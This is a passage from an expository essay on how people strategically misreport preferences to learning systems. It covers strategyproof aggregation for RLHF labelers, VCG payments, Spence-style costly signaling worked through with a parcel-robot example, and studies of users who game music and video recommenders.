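*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes how, under every strategyproof rule, the other people's reports determine a person's menu of outcomes, and an honest report gets her the one she likes best on that menu. In the greenhouse, suppose the other two gardeners request 17 and 19 °C. Under averaging, the third gardener's menu runs from 15.3 to 22 °C. She would like 22 best, but an honest request for 24 gets her only 20. Under the median, her menu is smaller, from 17 to 19 °C, and her honest request gets her 19, the best temperature on it.

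They also prove that two simple ways of aligning a model are strategyproof when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. One puts every question the model will face to a vote and follows the result. The other, random dictatorship, draws one person at random and does what that person wants. Each person's report counts only if they are drawn, so no one gains by lying.

Both rules stop exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. If six labelers slightly prefer answers with jokes and four detest them, a majority vote selects answers with jokes. In the greenhouse, the gardeners' losses total 26 at the average temperature, 29 at the median, and an average of 52 under random dictatorship. This comparison overstates the case for averaging because it assumes that the gardeners are honest under that rule too.

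Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a much harsher limit for the worst case. With k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. The proof uses Gibbard's two kinds of rule, which either follow one labeler or always choose between the same two options. Suppose the method follows one labeler out of ten, who values A at 1 and B at just under 1, while the other nine value B at 1 and A at 0. The method chooses A, which is worth 1 in total, although B would have been worth almost 10. A method that always chooses between the same two options does badly whenever nobody likes either one. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from the rule and not from errors in estimating what people want. The limit doesn't describe typical cases, though, and labelers who mostly agree would lose far less.

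To get around it, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and aim only for approximate honesty. Their method estimates each labeler's reward weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favorable medians within those margins. The guarantee holds only if rewards are linear in known features and the developer can set each feature of the model's average behavior independently of the others. Each feature is then a separate decision, like the temperature of the greenhouse. Length and politeness may come close to being independent in this way, but thoroughness and brevity clearly don't.

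Labelers can still gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. The bound on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many from each labeler halves it. The comparisons must also be informative about every policy a liar might bring about, which is more than ordinary RLHF theory requires. If all labelers are honest, the shortfall in welfare has two parts. If opinions are spread fairly evenly around the middle, one part shrinks as more labelers join, because the median approaches the mean. This doesn't happen if a large group has mild preferences and a small group has intense preferences the other way. The bound on the other part grows with the number of labelers, so if their number doubles, each must label four times as many pairs to keep the bound from rising.

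Payments can preserve the strength of people's preferences. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and public projects, charges each person for the harm their report does to others. Suppose a gardener loses $1 if the temperature is one degree off, $4 if it is two degrees off and $9 if it is three. Without the third gardener, the controller would choose 18 °C, and the other two would lose $2 between them. When she honestly asks for 24, the temperature becomes 20 and the others lose $10, so she pays $8. If she asks for 30 instead, she saves $12 on her own plants but pays an extra $24. Because the charge makes her bear everyone's losses, she does best when the controller minimizes the total, which requires an honest report from her.

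*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) extends this to people who can compare options but can't state their costs in figures. The main example is a grid operator that wants households to shift their heating or laundry to other times. The operator asks each household to choose between pairs of schedules, estimates its costs from the answers, and uses the estimates to set schedules and payments. Estimation errors again leave a small incentive to lie, which halves when the operator asks four times as many questions. The errors can also leave an honest household slightly worse off than if it had not taken part.

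The method fits electricity better than language models. It assumes that people's costs are linear in known features, that the operator knows how noisy their choices are, and that money can make up for any inconvenience. To use it on a language model, a developer would have to charge labelers whose opinions changed the model, and wealthy labelers could pay more easily. Fickinger and colleagues make a similar objection to voting schemes in which people pay to express stronger preferences.

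Another proposal uses influence instead of money as the reward for honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation app that asks drivers which of two descriptions of the traffic is right. Each driver reports a probability, and the app takes a weighted average, starting with equal weights. Later it checks the answers, for example against California's network of nearly 40,000 sensors in the road surface, and adjusts each driver's weight according to their accuracy. Drivers in this model want future influence or payment, and they get it by reporting honestly.

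Hao and Duan prove that the app's average shortfall then shrinks toward zero over time. With the median it does not, because the median never gives full weight to the most accurate driver, even if everyone tells the truth. Hao and Duan's method works because somebody can eventually find out whether Route A was congested. There is no obvious way to check whether an answer is kind or a joke is in bad taste, and labelers' interests are most likely to differ on those questions.

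### Do labelers really behave this way?

To steer a model on purpose, a labeler would need a rough idea of how the developer combines labels and what other labelers are likely to say. She would also have to care enough to try, even though she might never use the model. Few labelers seem likely to meet these conditions.

Some labelers aren't reporting their own wishes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes projects that treat labels as evidence about a question, not as votes. In a 2022 DeepMind project, researchers asked people whether a chatbot had broken rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". A labeler could slant her answer to suit her opinions, but this task gives her less room to do so than a question about which response she prefers.

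Developers may also face more ordinary problems. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats incentives as a way to get careful work from labelers, and reports that more than 20 percent of the labels in many datasets are noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that many labels don't express a preference at all, because people make up an answer on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found inconsistency that leaned in particular directions and so would not average out. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

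In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly reversed choices people had just made between pieces of text, and 91 percent of the reversals went unnoticed. People who don't notice such a reversal probably weren't following a careful strategy when they chose. But the texts were unfamiliar, and a labeler with a political cause might pay closer attention to answers about that cause.

No published study seems to show labelers deliberately misreporting their preferences to steer a language model. Kleine Buening and colleagues discuss this as a possible danger. Hao and Duan cite weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who lie about their experience or the devices they own. Neither example is very close to labelers steering a model. The workers lie to get better-paid tasks, and the forecasters may simply have learned that people resent getting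 caught in the rain more than carrying an umbrella they don't need.

The closest evidence comes from a laboratory voting experiment by Puppe and Rollmann, in which groups of five divided a budget among three public projects. Each participant was given an ideal division and earned more the closer the outcome came to it. When the outcome was the average of the votes and the best strategy was easy to see, participants voted for extremes, as the theory predicts. Fewer participants found the best strategy when it was harder to work out.

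Other groups used a version of the median that rescales the result to fit the budget. Participants voted truthfully more often than under averaging, though less often than the theory suggested. Many cast untruthful votes that served them as well as the truth would have. The rescaling also allowed some voters to get exactly their ideal division by misreporting, but none managed to. The median groups still had better outcomes overall. These results suggest that people will exaggerate if they know the rule, care about the outcome and can easily see how to influence it, conditions that few labelers meet.

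*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of whether people change their behavior when they know that a machine is learning from it. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game. Washington University in St. Louis, where the study took place, reports in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that these participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even at a cost to themselves. The change persisted after the researchers told them that the training had ended.

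These participants changed what they showed the learner, so a learner that treated their choices as everyday behavior would overestimate how often people reject unfair offers. That does not make the participants dishonest, since they may have been showing the AI how they thought it should play, which is closer to teaching than to manipulation. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and Kool told WashU that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

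Strategic labeling could also be happening unnoticed. In another of Wu's experiments, between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupt before the reward signal fell by half, which suggests that a few careless labelers would do limited damage. But the standard measure of reward model accuracy hardly changed over the same range, so a developer relying on it might miss a sizable group of labelers all pushing the model in the same direction.

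## Signal cost and when an expensive action can be believed

The gardener could ask for any temperature because asking cost her nothing. A learner can sometimes trust a message more if the sender gave something up to send it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when. In its model, an employer can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they will be, and education does not make them more productive. Education can distinguish good applicants from poor ones only if it costs the good ones less, counting time and effort as well as money. If it costs everyone the same, good and poor applicants will choose the same amount, whatever wages the employer offers.

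### Detours past the dock

Suppose an apartment building has a robot that cleans the corridors and carries parcels up from the lobby. Residents can ask it to deliver their parcels before it cleans. Half of them care strongly about fast delivery and half care only mildly, and the robot is supposed to give priority to those who care strongly. Since anyone can claim to care strongly, the robot counts how often each resident detours to its basement dock to ask in person.

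Suppose we measure each resident's costs on a scale where priority is worth 10 to that resident. Each detour costs a keen resident 1 and a casual resident 3. The walk may take both of them five minutes, but the keen resident values priority three times as much, so those minutes count for a third as much on her scale.

If the robot gives priority only after a certain number of detours, keen residents will make as many as 10. Casual residents will make at most 3, because a fourth would bring their cost to 12. Requiring 4 to 10 detours therefore separates the two groups, though at 10 a keen resident only breaks even.

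Now suppose a detour costs everyone 1. Both groups would make nine detours and neither would make 11. At 10, all residents are indifferent, so keen ones have no more reason to go than casual ones. Making the walk harder for everyone doesn't help tell the groups apart, because it only lowers the number at which both give up.

A difference in cost is necessary but not sufficient to make a signal believable, since signals must also come in suitable sizes. If residents could make only three detours or 11, everyone would choose three. Spence gives a similar example in which applicants can buy education only in fixed amounts.

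### Waste and pooling

The robot learns no more from 10 detours than from four, but a keen resident is left with 6 after four detours and nothing after 10. Any requirement between four and 10 can persist. For example, if the robot assumes that anyone who makes fewer than seven detours is a casual resident, keen residents will make seven, and the robot will never see evidence that fewer would be enough.

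Whether detours are worthwhile depends on what the robot would do without them. Spence's employer pays a worker whose ability is unknown the average for the group. The robot could likewise give each resident priority on a share of days equal to the probability that she is keen. If nobody made detours, everyone would have priority half the time, which is worth 5. If the robot requires four detours, keen residents get 6 and casual ones get 0. If 70 percent of residents were keen, everyone would get 7 without detours, so even the keen residents would be better off if the robot didn't count them. Spence derives a general rule for signals that can be any size: the senders who separate themselves can gain only if the other group's share of the population exceeds the ratio of the two costs, which is one third here. This comparison includes only the residents' payoffs, not any benefit to the building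 from a robot that knows which parcels are urgent.

There are also pooling equilibria. If half of the residents are keen and the robot requires at least six detours before it revises its estimate of a resident, all the residents will stay at home. A keen resident who made six detours would end up with 4, less than the 5 she gets by staying at home.

In another pooling equilibrium, every resident makes a detour. Suppose the robot treats residents who make no detours as casual, and those who make at least one as average. One detour then brings priority half the time, which is worth 5, so even casual residents make the trip and the robot learns nothing from it. Spence points out that some job requirements could survive in this way without conveying any information. This kind of pooling can occur even when detours are equally burdensome for everyone.

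### When someone does the unexpected

The pattern in which everyone stays at home depends on how the robot would respond to detours that never happen. The intuitive criterion, which ruled out pooling in the park, restricts those responses. Cho and Kreps formally defined it in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987).

Suppose a resident unexpectedly visits the dock twice. A casual resident would get 5 by staying at home but at most 10 − 6 = 4 by making the two visits, even if they convinced the robot that she was keen. A keen resident could get 8 by making them. The robot should therefore conclude that the visitor is keen, and once keen residents realize this, they will stop staying at home.

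The same test rules out requiring more detours than necessary. If the robot expects seven detours and a resident stops at four, it should still conclude that she is keen, because a casual resident would lose by making four whatever the robot concluded. This argument does not extend to three detours, because a casual resident could gain 1 by making three if the robot concluded that she was keen.

*Signaling Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that in Spence's game with two types, where a signal can be any size, only the least-cost separating equilibrium passes the test. The argument can fail with three types, because a signal that would suit the middle type might also tempt the lowest, which could hope to be mistaken for the highest. A stricter test, called D1, restores the result. It rules out a type as the sender of a signal if some other type would gain from sending it under every response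 that lets the first type at least break even.

According to Wolitzky, the intuitive criterion relies on an implicit speech in which the sender explains that only certain types could have a reason to act as she did. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that if players can make such speeches, the speeches should be part of the game.

Kreps and Sobel are uneasy about what happens when nearly everyone is of the better type. If 99 percent of residents were keen, the robot could give everyone priority 99 percent of the time, worth 9.9, with no detours. But if detours can be any length, the criterion rejects this arrangement. The keen residents must each walk the equivalent of three and a third detours to set themselves apart from the remaining 1 percent, which leaves them with 6.7. Setting themselves apart from so few people seems a poor reason to walk that far. Kreps and Sobel mention a rival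 test, by Mailath and colleagues, that selects pooling in such cases.

A learner that assumes noisily rational choice avoids part of the problem, because it gives every action some probability under every goal, so Bayes' rule always applies. But its conclusion from a surprising action depends heavily on how much noise it assumes. A learner that adapts by trial and error may not follow the criterion either. The stay-at-home pattern is a strict equilibrium, and Sahitaj and colleagues found that standard algorithms can converge to strict pooling equilibria as well as strict separating ones.

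### Do honest signals have to be expensive?

Biologists have argued about a similar question since 1975, when Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle. He suggested that features such as a stag's huge antlers show a male's quality because they make it harder for him to survive. The usual summary of the principle is that signals are honest because they are costly. Alan Grafen's 1990 game-theoretic model did much to win the principle acceptance. Kreps and Sobel call that model virtually identical to Spence's, with a continuous range of types.

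Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that the principle is wrong and that biologists accepted it anyway. In the detour example, suppose keen residents pass the dock on their way home, so detours cost them nothing, while each one still costs a casual resident 3. A demand of four detours still separates the groups, at no cost to either. Now suppose instead that each detour costs keen residents 1 and casual ones nothing. The keen residents now bear a handicap, but the casual ones can copy them at no cost, so the signal is worthless. The signal in the first case is honest because faking it would cost a casual resident 12. The keen residents' total cost doesn't matter, as long as it is less than 10.

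Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom argued in 2001 that honest signals can be cheap if lying would be costly. The cost of a lie can also come later, when somebody finds out. Spence says signal costs take the place of reputation in his model, because job applicants are in the market too rarely to build one. The robot, though, deals with the same residents every day, so a free request for priority could be informative if the robot stopped believing residents who left their urgent parcels unopened for a week.

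Later work by some of the same biologists supports the distinction between costly signals and costly lies. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes experiments that tested this distinction on people whose interests conflicted. The results favored the hypothesis that communication stays honest only if the balance of costs and benefits differs between high- and low-quality senders, over the handicap principle's hypothesis that costs to high-quality senders are enough. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion from theory.

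Well-known models of begging by young animals predict that begging is honest at only one level of cost, which is proportional to what feeding the offspring costs the parent. *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) shows that this holds only if the cost of begging doesn't depend on the offspring's condition. When it does, begging can be honest at many different costs.

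Signals can also be honest only part of the time. Suppose the robot asks for three detours, one fewer than it needs for full separation. Keen residents always make them, and casual residents make them one time in nine. A resident who has made three detours is then keen with probability 0.9, so she gets priority on 90 percent of days. A casual resident gains 9 from this priority and loses 9 by making the detours, so she has no reason to change how often she makes them. Keen residents net 6, the same as under full separation at four detours.

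Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated evolution in a game where one animal may signal its need to another. When both handicap signaling and partly honest signaling were possible, the partly honest kind was far more likely to evolve. Machines may have more trouble learning it, since Sahitaj and colleagues' algorithms mostly failed to converge when the only equilibrium required randomizing.

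### What a false demonstration costs

Demonstrations can have the property that Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom described, because a person enjoys her favorite option while demonstrating it and gives up reward if she demonstrates something else. Fickinger and colleagues use this property to avoid the impossibility result for several people sharing one learner.

In their model, several people take turns choosing what a robot does. Each person knows how much reward every option brings her, but the robot sees only her choices. After everyone has had the same number of turns, the robot makes one choice for the whole group. For example, three gardeners might take turns using a planting robot. On each turn, the robot plants a row of whatever the gardener picks in her own bed. Afterwards, it plants a single row in a shared bed. One gardener values a row of tomatoes at 0.6, lettuce at 0.3 and orchids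 at 0.1.

Her truthfulness is the fraction of her turns on which she picks her favorite. Fickinger and colleagues prove that any plan with truthfulness below a given level is strictly dominated by a truthful one, meaning that it leaves her worse off whatever the others do, if

number of turns > best reward ÷ ((1 − truthfulness level) × gap to the next option)

With a best reward of 0.6, a gap of 0.3 and a truthfulness level of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3) = 20. If she has more than 20 turns, she can't gain from a plan in which she picks tomatoes less than 90 percent of the time.

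The proof compares what she loses by lying with the most she could gain. She loses at least 0.3 for every row of lettuce she plants in place of tomatoes, and the robot's single row can't be worth more than 0.6 to her. Three such rows would lose her at least 0.9, so she never benefits from planting a third, however many turns she has. The theorem therefore limits the number of lies, and with more turns those lies become a smaller part of what the robot sees.

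A robot that needs to know only her favorite crop needs fewer turns. Suppose it counts the crop she picks most often as her vote and plants whichever crop gets the most votes. To change her vote, she would have to choose something other than tomatoes about half the time. Setting the truthfulness level to 1/2 in the formula gives 4, so five turns are enough to make an honest vote her best strategy. The rule achieves this with no dictator and more than two possible outcomes, which would be impossible if people could change their votes without giving anything up.

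A related theorem uses a weight, β, for how much a person values the reward from her own demonstration relative to the reward from the robot's choice. For a single choice, honesty is best under every possible rule if β is greater than the highest reward divided by the smallest gap between someone's best and next-best options. For this gardener, that threshold is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2.

Even a lower weight reduces manipulation. In the earlier vote on three crops, a third of all possible preferences gave a gardener reason to lie, namely those in which her second choice was worth more than 1/3. Now suppose her vote is also a demonstration, which counts as much for her as the robot's choice does. An honest vote brings her the value of her favorite plus 1/3 from the three-way tie, and a dishonest one brings her twice the value of her second choice. Lying pays only if

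2 × value of second choice > value of favorite + 1/3

A gardener with values of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 would lie if votes were free, but not if she had to demonstrate. One with values of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 would lie in either case. In their follow-up paper, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that only one ninth of preferences are still open to manipulation when votes are demonstrations. Their first paper gave one ninth as the share that stops being manipulable, but the inequality above supports the later figure, which means that two ninths stop being manipulable.

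They also returned to the gridworld where a simulated person had misled inverse reinforcement learning. She became honest once the weight on her own demonstration exceeded about 100, and the robot then served the two people much better overall. That weight isn't directly comparable with β in the theorem, because she balanced reward against a squared distance between feature totals.

These results depend on how long the robot acts after it finishes learning. In the theorem about turns, it acts only once. If it planted 1,000 rows in the shared bed, the gardener could gain up to 1,000 times as much from misleading it, and the 20 turns would become 20,000. Most people would buy a robot to do more work than they put into teaching it. People who label a language model's outputs lose nothing of this kind when they choose an answer they like less, since they don't have to live with it.

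Honest demonstrations may also reveal too little. Suppose one gardener values three crops at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second crop has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither gardener would demonstrate it. To learn more than people's favorites, Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't chosen that option before. Because people prefer to have their rewards early, they choose the options in order of preference, which reveals their whole ranking.

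The robot then scores the options by rank, although half the time it chooses at random. With M options, the best achievable total exceeds the robot's by a factor that grows no faster than √(M log M), even in the worst case. This guarantee is modest but doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay, the chatbot that pranksters corrupted, would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts instead of anonymous ones. That would probably have kept out the racist messages. But posting such messages from a work account is risky whether or not the person means them, so the risk deters sincere messages as well as insincere ones. Tay's developers still wouldn't have learned what the pranksters really wanted.

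### Rich users, busy users and wrong guesses

Detours show how much someone cares only if everyone's time is worth about the same. Suppose that a third of residents have plenty of time, so that a detour costs them a third as much as it costs an ordinary resident, and another third have so little time that it costs them three times as much. Each detour then has these costs, still on the scale where priority is worth 10:

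| | Plenty of time | Ordinary schedule | Very little time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Casual | 1 | 3 | 9 |

A casual resident with free afternoons now looks exactly like a keen one with an ordinary schedule, and a keen resident with two jobs looks like someone who barely cares. If the robot gives priority to everyone who makes four detours, it will serve the casual resident and neglect the one with two jobs. The same would happen to rich and poor users of a service that asked people to pay to show how much they cared.

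A robot that took this into account would treat detours as weaker evidence. If all six kinds of resident are equally common and those with a cost of 1 or less make the detours, the probability that a resident is keen is 2/3 if she makes them and 1/3 if she doesn't. The difference in priority is then worth only 3.3, so four detours are no longer worthwhile for someone whose cost is 1 per detour. Requiring two or three would still work, but the signal would be wrong a third of the time. *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) proposes a refinement for situations like this, where a sender's cost is only loosely related to what the receiver wants to know. The test considers groups of similar types that might deviate together, and avoids selecting separating equilibria that make little sense.

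People with identical costs can also face different demands. Spence imagines men and women with the same abilities and education costs, and an employer who forms separate beliefs about each group. The employer might expect 1.1 units of education from a productive man and 1.9 from a productive woman. Productive people in each group get the education expected of them, which confirms the employer's beliefs and gives the employer no reason to change them. Spence calls the women's situation a "lower level equilibrium trap". The robot could also set unequal demands if it kept separate records for each floor and came to expect four detours from the second floor and nine from the third. A keen resident would keep 6 on the second floor and 1 on the third, and the robot's predictions would be perfect on both.

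A learner may also be wrong about costs. If a detour costs casual residents 2 instead of 3, they gain 2 by making four detours, and a robot that requires four will conclude that everyone is keen. Requiring six leaves some margin for error, because it separates the groups as long as each detour costs keen residents less than 1.67 and casual residents more than that, but keen residents must each make two extra detours. Spence's employer eventually discovers how productive each worker is and can correct a mistaken belief, but a reward learner often never sees the reward, so it might keep misreading detours for years.

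Some actions cost so much that few people would take them just to influence a learner. Spence's example is owning a house, which can help someone get a loan, but few people would buy one for that reason, so in the terms used here it remains a cue. Similarly, if a resident moves to an apartment next to the lobby, the robot may learn something about how she likes to live, and it can infer with fair confidence that she didn't move to influence what it learns.

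## Actions that misstate a preference in order to get it served

A listener skips a song she enjoys because she expects that if she plays it to the end, the music service will play similar songs all evening. Taken literally, the skip is false, since it suggests that she dislikes the song. She misstates this one preference so that the service gets her others right. The gardener who asks for extra heat and the labeler who exaggerates to outweigh other labelers are different, because they want something the learner would not provide if they signaled their preferences accurately.

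Her skip falls somewhere between teaching and deceit. Similarly, the person in the office example slightly preferred paperclips but made one paperclip and one staple to get the best response from the robot.

### When skipping a good song pays

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each recommendation in the way that is best for her at that moment. A strategic user responds in the way that maximizes her total enjoyment over the whole series of recommendations, given her belief, correct or not, about how the service chooses them.

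Suppose the song is worth 3 to the listener and skipping it is worth 0. Most other songs of its kind are worth 1 to her, while the service's usual selection is worth 2 per song. She has time for ten more songs and believes that half of them will be of this kind if she plays the song, and none if she skips it.

- Playing it: 3 + (5 × 1) + (5 × 2) = 18
- Skipping it: 0 + (10 × 2) = 20

A strategic listener skips the song and ends up 2 units better off than a naive listener, who plays it. If there were fewer than six songs to come, she would do better to play it. If she believes that the service uses only thumbs-up ratings, she can play the song, withhold the rating and get 3 + 20 = 23.

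A naive user's behavior would not depend on what they believed about the algorithm or on whether they expected recommendations later. Cen and colleagues could therefore test for strategic behavior, without knowing what anyone really liked, by changing one of these factors at a time and seeing whether behavior changed.

### The music player experiment

The researchers built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways. The player chose songs at random from a bank of 196, regardless of what participants did, so the songs could not account for differences between groups.

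Half the participants read that the study was testing an algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that it was about what music the general population likes. Everyone then had a five-minute warm-up, with instructions to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, a third of the participants read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would pay more attention to listening time. The rest got no new information. Combining the two accounts of the study's purpose with these three conditions made six groups.

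People who read that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who read that listening time mattered. The ratio is about 1.8, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. People given no new information fell in between. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who didn't, and made 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song. They also clicked the player's other controls more often.

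Cen and colleagues argue that the results can't be explained by participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Each participant saw only one account of the study's purpose, which didn't say what the algorithm tracked, yet the prospect of recommendations led people to click more even on controls that no instructions mentioned. People who read about listening time cut back on likes, which their instructions didn't mention either. The prospect of recommendations also added 5.6 quick skips among people under 35 but only 1.3 among older people, a difference that a general wish to please would not obviously produce. The drop in likes is the weakest evidence, because a participant trying to help might well stop using likes after reading that something else counted.

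One result fits the theory less well. The descriptions should have had a larger effect on people who expected recommendations, because they had more reason to care how the algorithm works. The researchers were surprised to find no strong evidence of this. They suggest that participants believed likes matter most, whatever they had just read. Another possibility is that people took the descriptions partly as instructions.

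The experiment also can't show whether any particular like was sincere. Using the thumbs-up more often when it counts for more is an ordinary way to teach the algorithm and doesn't require misstating a preference. The evidence of misstatement comes from a later survey question about whether people ever "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT classified 47 percent of the answers as clearly strategic, 28 percent as not strategic and 25 percent as unclear. The 47 percent is a rough figure, because the shares varied widely over ten runs and the question included examples of strategic behavior.

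Some of the answers describe clear misstatements. One person withheld a thumbs-up from songs they liked, because they might like only one type of song by that artist. Another gave a thumbs-up to a song they disliked for the sake of the band, explaining, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. One person marked things they disliked as liked to be "purposefully unpredictable", which is closer to hiding their preferences than to teaching them to the system.

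### What a skip hides

Suppose 100 people hear the song that is the listener's guilty pleasure. Forty play it, 20 enjoy it but skip it, and 40 skip it because they dislike it. A service that takes skips literally will conclude that none of the 60 who skip enjoys the song, when a third of them do.

This pooling does no harm while the service keeps its current algorithm, because all 60 want no more songs of that kind. It becomes a problem if the service adopts a new algorithm that can play an old favorite now and then without adding a dozen songs like it. The 20 secret fans would welcome that, but the old data groups them with the people who can't stand the song.

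In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) model this problem with a service that commits to an algorithm and a user who understands it and decides how to behave. Their main example is a film service that allows for only three types of user: those who click on horror, those who click on comedies and those who click on both. Suppose it has ten films of each kind, and a user enjoys seven of the horror films and four of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she enjoys, her clicks on comedies rule out the horror-only type, so the service shows her both kinds equally and she clicks on 55 percent of what she sees. If she ignores the comedies, the service shows her almost nothing but horror, and she clicks on about 70 percent.

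The service earns money from clicks, so it gains too. Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting a strategic user never leaves the service worse off than a naive one would, as long as the service doesn't change its algorithm.

Suppose the service now plans to remove films that reviewers have flagged as toxic, which happen to be the six comedies she dislikes and four of the horror films she enjoys. Based on its data, the service predicts that she will click on three of the six remaining horror films and none of the comedies, so her click rate will fall from 70 to 50 percent. In fact, she would start clicking on comedies and ignoring horror. The service would then show her the four comedies she enjoys, and she would click nearly every time.

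These numbers are contrived, but Cen and colleagues prove that a service can make this kind of mistake. Its predictions can be badly wrong even if the change to the algorithm is small and its models can describe almost any pattern of clicks. Adding another model of users can also backfire. If the new model matches the clicks of someone who is hiding a taste, but leads the service to recommend films she doesn't want, she has to find another way to hide her taste, which may involve fewer clicks.

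A field experiment shows that behavior with a passing cause can have lasting effects on a platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studied a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from how people responded to the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds, and they remained more engaged after the campaign ended. These users weren't necessarily signaling anything, but the recommender still treated their response as evidence of their tastes.

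If a service tracks how long people spend on each post because likes are unreliable, Cen and colleagues expect users to find out and start scrolling strategically. They recommend designing algorithms that give users no reason to misstate their preferences, for example by offering a choice of algorithms or better ways to give feedback. The listener wouldn't need to skip her song if she had a button for "I like this, but don't play more like it".

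### Minorities who exaggerate

Her skip affected only her own recommendations. But when a service learns what to expect from a whole group, one member's misstatements can make things harder for the others. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) show this in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, using a signaling game where the service and its users have exactly the same goal.

A video app might have a majority of users who like football and a minority who like chess, with both groups enjoying nearly all clips of funny animals. During a trial period, the app shows everyone all three kinds of clip and records what they watch. It then settles on one kind for each user, as if they had simply watched what they liked. In the equilibrium that Haupt and colleagues describe, the chess fans skip every animal clip and watch every chess clip, including those they dislike, while the football fans just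 watch what they like.

Chess fans skip the animal clips because football fans watch them too, and a user who has watched only animal clips looks like a football fan. A user who has watched nothing looks more like a chess fan, but in this example that holds only if chess fans make up more than 40 percent of users. If they were a smaller minority, watching extra chess would still help them, but skipping the animal clips would not.

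When some chess fans exaggerate, they also hurt the rest. The app learns to associate chess fans with extreme behavior, so one who behaves naturally looks less like a chess fan. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, each member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the others in the group stopped. In their example, the app could have shown everyone animal clips and pleased people almost as much, with no distortion.

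One remedy they propose is an automatic incognito mode, in which the app announces that it will ignore whether people watch animal clips. Chess fans could then watch them freely, but the app would have less evidence about who likes chess. In a survey of 100 American TikTok users for the same paper, nearly 60 percent said they did something to shape their feeds. One respondent watched videos from the right categories to the end, "even if I am not interested in that particular video".

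People with common tastes sometimes misstate their preferences to help people with rare ones. A recommender that reduces everyone's ratings to a few main patterns may lose a small group's tastes entirely, even if every user rates sincerely. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove that mainstream users can sometimes correct this by rating a niche item higher than their true preference. If they inflate the rating too much, the recommender may wrongly treat them as fans of the niche. In a simulation based on data from the book site Goodreads, this kind of collective action improved recommendations for the niche readers it targeted and barely reduced overall accuracy. Of 100 people the researchers surveyed, 32 had deliberately engaged with content or avoided it to influence other people's feeds.

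### Misleading behavior without a message

People also mislead recommenders without meaning to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, models a user as having both impulsive and long-term preferences, and treats the long-term ones as what the user really wants. Someone who watches celebrity gossip until 2 a.m. and regrets it has given the app plenty of evidence that she wants more gossip, though she never intended her viewing as a signal.

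The listener's skip is a signal, because she would play the song if the app kept no records. The gossip viewer would watch the same clips either way, so her viewing is a cue. A private mode would therefore help the listener, but the gossip viewer would still stay up just as late.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while she works but gets drawn into lively music and listens to it for longer. She decides deliberately whether to start listening, but impulsively when to stop. Suppose she listens to ten songs at a time when the music is lively and five when it is calm. A service designed to maximize her listening time will offer lively music unless she turns it down more than half the time. To get calm music, she has to refuse lively music she would happily have listened to, because her impulsive listening leads the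 service to favor it.

### Feeds and chatbots in everyday use

Recent studies confirm that many people try to shape their feeds, but most of what they describe is sincere. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a survey of 591 people in which 53 percent of TikTok users and 54 percent of Netflix users said they rated content to see more or less of the same, which is the intended use of ratings. A better sign of strategic behavior is that 51 percent of TikTok users and 31 percent of Netflix users said they scrolled past unwanted content faster than they otherwise would, or changed how they interacted with other content. Even so, people who scroll faster for this reason are exaggerating a dislike they already have.

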